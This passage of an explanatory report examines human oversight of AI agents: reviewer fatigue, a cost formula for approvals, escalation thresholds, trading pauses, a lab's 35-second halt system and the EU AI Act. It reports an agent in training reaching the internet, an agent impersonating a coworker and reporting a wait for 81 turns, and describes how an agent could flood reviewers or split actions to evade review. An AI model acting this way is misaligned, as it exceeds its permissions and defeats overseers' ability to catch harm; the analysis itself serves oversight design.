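In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem is more fundamental than too many prompts, because "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's action, a person needs to know the subject, follow what the agent has been doing and think critically. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. When an agent takes over the work and leaves the person to approve technical details in rapid succession, those abilities weaken.

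The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare emergency when the system needs help. Coding agents add another problem because the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason to approve the agent's requests.

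Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop through training, though they do not show that it has happened. If AI developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries. These summaries make users less likely to review carefully, so their next approvals are even less reliable. This would be a runaway process, but delay would not be its cause.

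The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Research on older automation gives good reason to expect people to lose vigilance and skill. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts and on early studies of other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial supports their claim about fatigue, but it occurred within one session, so it can't show whether people lose skill over months.

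They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Developers who learn to review plans and leave commands to a classifier are arguably adapting. They also answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that tired users rarely study explanations, which can also be wrong or make people trust the agent too much.

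Automatic review solves part of the problem, because a classifier is not subject to fatigue and leaves people with far fewer prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent can act freely and automating checks that don't need human judgement, so that experts can focus where they are needed. They also suggest letting people review related actions as a batch.

But automatic review does nothing to preserve skill, and may speed up its loss, because developers see even less of what the agent does. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts, and the developer has to judge an action flagged as dangerous in a session that may have run unwatched for hours. Bainbridge described this situation. People in Anthropic's trial had answered prompts throughout the session, so the trial gives no catch rate for someone called in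 only after the blocks.

Automatic review can also move the workload to a later stage. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for other developers to review). These users may have been more productive anyway. But if auto mode caused the increase and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has about a quarter more code to check. Fatigue could then reappear in code review, which many developers still do carefully.

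Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, as Anthropic did in its trial. A company that planted harmless errors in everyday work could measure its reviewers' catch rate and give them a break when it fell. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse such records to judge employees' performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work to improve their score.

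## Choosing which decisions wait for a person

Auto mode in Claude Code and the sandbox in Codex let most of an agent's actions run immediately and hold back a few for approval. In a 2026 article on its Radar site, the technology publisher O'Reilly proposed this division as a general design for autonomous AI systems. Routine actions take a "fast path" and run immediately within pre-authorised limits. Actions take a "slow path" and wait for approval if they are irreversible or cross a boundary, for example by opening sensitive data or using a tool in a new way.

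The limits on a fast path can be tightened without stopping the agent. A monitoring system tracks everything the agent does. If the agent's behaviour starts to drift, the system can take away tools, restrict the data the agent may read, or send more of its actions to a person.

An O'Reilly article argues against checking every step because the waits add up over a long task and a fault in the checking system stops all the work. Teams then quietly bypass the checks, as many Claude Code users have done. The article gives no measurements to support its claim that the overhead of universal checking grows exponentially. If each check adds about the same overhead, the total grows in proportion to the number of checks, although queues can make it grow much faster once reviewers are near capacity.

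The article's categories are also too broad to settle individual cases. "Actions that affect external systems or users" would include every reply a customer-service agent sends. A designer needs a way to compare the harm a review might prevent with the drawbacks of the review.

### When is it worth asking?

Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful, and the harm would cost L. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer with a catch rate of c reduces the expected loss to p × L × (1 − c), but the company also pays for the reviewer's time and for the wait. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

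chance of error × loss × catch rate > cost of review + cost of waiting

For example, an agent might be about to make a change to a customer database that has a 1% chance of doing $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $500. A reviewer earning $100 an hour needs three minutes to check the change, which costs $5, and waiting an hour for the answer holds up $100 worth of work. The total cost of review is $105.

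| Catch rate | Expected saving | Saving minus the $105 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $68 | −$37 |
| 21% | $105 | $0 |
| 60% | $300 | $195 |
| 100% | $500 | $395 |

A reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands would be worth asking, but one as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's trial, who caught 13.6%, would not.

By the same formula, other remedies may be cheaper than a better reviewer. If the answer came in ten minutes instead of an hour, the cost of review would fall to about $22, and even the 13.6% reviewer would be worth asking. If a backup cut the possible damage from $50,000 to $1,000, the expected loss would be only $10, and no reviewer would be worth $105. If an automatic check stopped 89% of harmful changes, a person reviewing the changes it let through could save at most the remaining expected loss of $55.

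This simple version leaves out two losses. Reviewers sometimes refuse good actions, and the value lost that way belongs on the right-hand side. The harm from waiting may also grow with the length of the wait. In a runaway system like the one in the first section, waiting can do more damage than the review prevents.

### Reviewers who tire

The formula treats each request separately, but every request lengthens the queue for the others and uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect on attention. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A program called a guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions scoring below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

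The reviewer judges perfectly until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there because the model includes no rest.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending a larger share of actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second, so the safest share lies somewhere between none and all.

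| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people. The finding that escalating everything is worse follows from that assumption. If reviewers caught the same share of dangerous actions however many actions they reviewed, sending them more would never let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's trial found a decline within sessions, but its testers were far from perfect even at the start. The percentages in the table are also a poor guide to ordinary work, where far fewer than two in three actions are dangerous.

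Turan's curve shows how an unnecessary request can do harm. Suppose a reviewer is past capacity and 20 more requests will arrive that day, each with an expected loss of $500. One additional request lowers the catch rate for all 20 by two percentage points. This adds a hidden cost of $200 on average, nearly twice the visible cost of $105.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan compared a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions with one that escalates 26%, again with a capacity of 25. With 50 harmless actions ahead of it, the malicious action gets past the reviewer 40% of the time under the stricter guard and never under the more lenient one. At about 100 harmless actions, the lenient guard begins to fail too.

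### When to take over, and when to hand back

Some supervisors decide who should be in control for the next hour, instead of judging single actions. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this choice for an agent whose errors come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the misleading output of that edit may lead to another mistake. In the model,

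error rate now = usual rate + a boost from each past error, which fades with time

The supervisor can let the agent work alone or take charge of the project with the agent assisting. Direct control is more reliable but uses more resources, and each handover uses some too. While in control, the supervisor also chooses how much effort to spend on checking, which makes one error less likely to cause others.

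As a simplified example, suppose an agent usually makes 0.2 errors an hour. Each error raises the rate by 1 error an hour, and this increase halves every 20 minutes. An error costs $100, including its consequences, and a person can prevent errors by taking control at an extra cost of $60 an hour. Human control saves money whenever the rate is above 0.6 errors an hour.

After one error the rate jumps to 1.2 and takes about 26 minutes to fall back to 0.6. Taking over for those 26 minutes saves about $11, so it isn't worthwhile if the two handovers cost more than that in total. After two errors in quick succession, it is worth keeping control for 46 minutes, which saves about $46. A supervisor might therefore reasonably ignore a single error but step in after two close together.

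Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of errors promptly, and note that their analysis leaves out detection delay. In the example, a 20-minute delay reduces the saving after one error from $11 to about 50 cents, because the period of raised risk is nearly over by then. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays may make sustained supervision more valuable, since a supervisor who is already checking does not need an alarm.

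Detection may well be slow in practice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible about two-thirds of a run later. The sample included only failed runs, so it omits errors that somebody caught early.

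The evidence that errors cluster is promising but exploratory. Yan and colleagues found that including the history of earlier errors improved forecasts on 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors and on a separate set of 9,017 agent decisions. This does not prove that one error causes another, because some tasks may be harder throughout and so produce many errors. A supervisor can treat an error as a warning of more in either case, but catching it will prevent later errors only if errors cause one another.

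In simulated projects, a switching policy that Yan and colleagues trained by trial and error scored better than permanent human control or permanent autonomy. Permanent human control still produced the best final quality, but at the highest cost.

### Planning for the wait

Once a designer has chosen a decision for review, the system needs a delay budget, which is the longest wait after which an answer is still useful. For a loop that people correct continuously, the budget comes from the stability limits in the first section. For a single approval, it depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose an approved price stays acceptable for five minutes. If delivering the request, noticing it, reading it and carrying out the purchase take 220 seconds, the request can spend at most 80 seconds in a queue. If the wait would be longer, the system should not add the request to the queue, because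 the answer would arrive too late.

The system needs a safe fallback while it waits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents in finance and specifies a fallback for each. A loan-processing agent at the middle level pauses before each change to a record until a person, who can see which record will change, approves it. An agent at the next level closes low-risk alerts about suspicious trades by itself and asks for help with the rest. The main risk at that level is the handover, because the person has not been following the work. At the highest level, an agent that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds cannot wait for anyone, so its fallback is a safe state that engineers have defined and tested beforehand.

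The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If the action is worth less than its expected loss, silence should count as a refusal. The database change has an expected loss of $500, so an agent should drop it if it is worth only $200. If the change is worth $2,000, going ahead is better on average, though a company might still refuse when the loss would fall on other people. For a robotaxi in a traffic lane, doing nothing is harmful, as the dark-signal backlog in San Francisco showed. Its default should be to reach a place where it can wait safely.

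Without a time limit, an agent can wait indefinitely. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the task unfinished and the account still renamed. A time-out could have brought in a person much sooner, though it would not have prevented the first mistake.

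Every approval, like the price approval in the first section, needs an expiry time and a recheck just before the action. It should also cover one exact action and work only once. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but a language model rewrites its request each time, and the new wording may not match the old.

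Standing permissions also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an institution's claim about an agent's reliability should lapse after a set period, or sooner if the agent gets a new model, new tools or wider access. The fast path would then close until somebody tested the changed agent.

### Checking a sample of the rest

If nobody looks at the actions that run automatically, the company cannot tell whether its estimate of p is right. It can check by having people review a random sample afterwards. This adds no delay because the actions have already happened, and reviewers can work at a steady pace.

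To justify leaving a type of action unreviewed, the sample must be large enough to show that the chance of harm is too low for review to be worthwhile. For the database change, with a catch rate of 60%, that means below 0.35%. If reviewers examine n randomly chosen actions and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. They therefore need a clean sample of about 860 actions, or about 1,430 if they also miss 40% of harmful actions when sampling. Such samples are feasible for common types of action, but sampling provides little evidence about a type that occurs only ten times a year.

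### Controllers for what is too fast

Requiring approval does not help when harm develops faster than a person can respond. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injection in an engine, where engineers define the limits in advance and the machine enforces them automatically. Adding a person just to confirm a predetermined decision would provide a "veneer of human oversight".

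An automatic controller can also allow a system more freedom than a person could. Suppose an error doubles every 10 seconds and becomes harmful at a certain level. A controller that acts within one second can let the error reach 93% of that level before intervening. A person who needs 30 seconds has to start when the error is at 12.5% of that level, where normal fluctuations may cause many false alarms. The controller can hold the error within bounds while a person works out the cause.

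The limits are only as good as the designers' knowledge of the system. The emergency system in the Spanish grid, for example, made the overvoltage worse. Manheim and Homewood argue that automatic control is enough on its own only if the designers have formally described every situation in which the limits must hold. Designers can do this for a fuel pump but not for an AI agent that can use any program on a computer. They can still enforce simple limits on a general-purpose agent's money, data and network access, but some harmful actions will fall within those limits.

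### Stopping instead of asking

Another option is to pause the whole process without asking anyone to approve a particular action. Futures exchanges do this when prices move too fast. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a single fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. that day. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

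Falling prices can cause further falls because many investors place stop-loss orders, which automatically sell when the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected this danger and paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the industry, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. Buyers could therefore place new orders before the waiting stop-loss orders took effect.

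After the pause, selling pressure eased and the E-Mini recovered, and then so did a fund that tracks the same index. The price rose even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause. It points out that share prices had been falling in step with the E-Mini and kept falling steeply after the pause began. This comparison is better evidence than the recovery alone, because any pause that begins at the day's lowest price will be followed by higher prices, whether or not it helps. But the comparison covers only one event, and it comes from the company that designed the pause. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, reports that the number of orders waiting in the market remained much lower than before the crash, so trading had not returned to normal.

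The pause worked like the waiting period in act-and-wait control, described in the section on remote driving. It stopped earlier sales from triggering new ones until traders had responded to them. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee of the US regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short another time. The length has to suit whoever responds. Trading programs can place an order in a fraction of a second, but a person investigating the cause would need minutes.

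A pause is safe only if the system stays still while it lasts. On 6 May 2010, pausing the futures market did not stop trading in the connected share market. CME Group (2010) afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

The trading pause also ended by itself. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that most human interventions should too. For example, a driver who sees small children approaching should be able to suspend automatic parking until they have passed, and the car should then continue. An emergency stop ends the process, which makes people reluctant to use it and leaves them to restart the process. A temporary intervention is less disruptive, so people can use it on weaker evidence.

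In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt the output of the company's own AI models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and the output stops if the system itself fails.

The limit is useful because it is specific enough for an outsider to hold the company to it, but it covers only the last step, the halt itself. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an agent in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A 35-second halt would have made up less than half a percent of that time.

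OpenAI has since removed the person from this decision. If the monitoring system now detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it stops the job automatically and alerts the security staff. The remaining 35-second delay occurs because stored permission checks take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Even 35 seconds can matter when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, and in 35 seconds that many agents can do as much work as one agent does in 97 hours.

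### Where the rule can fail

The rule depends on estimates that people may get badly wrong. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, each time in a different role. It labelled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Real reviewers might differ more or less than this, but a company that relies on one person's labels partly adopts that person's tolerance for risk. A regulator acting on wrong labels, like the one in Itkin's second simulation, can also punish the wrong agents.

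Rare disasters cause a larger error. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful database changes cost $50,000 but the hundredth costs $10 million. The average loss is then about $150,000, and asking the 13.6% reviewer saves $203 instead of $68. Asking is now worthwhile when it wasn't before, because of an event the company has probably never seen. Where such a loss is possible, requiring review for the whole category is safer than trusting a calculated average.

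Small steps that each pass review can also add up to serious harm. An agent with a limit of $500 per payment can make a hundred payments of $400. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum by a developer of monitoring tools, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action can be harmless alone, but together they can amount to stealing the data and deleting the original. The limits therefore need to cover running totals and sequences as well as single actions. In a reply, Remy Wehrung asks why anyone would give one agent all three permissions. Withholding one of them may be simpler than recognising every dangerous combination.

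The problem is harder when the system itself decides what to escalate. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Developers who penalise an agent for delays may train it to ask less often, or to divide a large action into parts too small to trigger a review. An agent trying to get something past its reviewer could flood the reviewer with harmless requests, as in Turan's simulation.

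The decision to escalate should rest at least partly with something the agent can't influence, such as limits enforced by other software or a separate AI reviewer. Random sampling also helps because the agent can't predict which actions people will examine. A separate AI reviewer may still share the agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same company.

### When to review everything

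Reviewing every action makes sense when there are few actions, each matters a great deal, and waiting does little harm, as with the plans that engineers send to a Mars rover.

Turan's model is consistent with this, because reviewers tire only when they exceed their capacity. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could handle all 125 actions without tiring, and in the model no dangerous action would get through. The choice is then between paying four more people and accepting the errors of selective review. For surgery or the release of a dangerous chemical, paying them may be much better.

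A new system is another good candidate for full review, because nobody yet knows how often it makes serious mistakes. A company can review everything for the first few weeks, then move common actions to the fast path as evidence accumulates. During that period, it should also plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch.

A person should review some decisions even if the review rarely changes the result. Herrmann argues that people must be able to veto automated decisions such as identifying suspected welfare fraud, where a system may treat people with dual citizenship unfairly. A person accused of fraud may also want someone who can listen to an explanation and take responsibility. The cost formula leaves out this benefit. A reviewer who approves everything within seconds does not provide it, so reviewers need enough time and authority to disagree.

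### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its recommendations. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

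The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so selective oversight can in principle comply. Its strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

*Article 14 at runtime* argues that effective oversight of AI agents requires a recorded decision to allow, refuse or escalate each consequential action. This interpretation is not official, and its author develops software that keeps such records. The approach would still let most actions run automatically. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments, compares it to banks that score every transaction and send a small fraction to people. Manheim and Homewood, who are more sceptical of the law, say the Act assumes that human oversight works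 without offering evidence or clearly defining what it requires.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, shortly before the first were due to take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and migration | 2 December 2027 |
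| Systems built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's 2026 amending regulation also allows exceptions for some of these products. Where another safety law gives at least equal protection, the European Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, including human oversight. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. When the Commission writes further rules for civil aviation, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.
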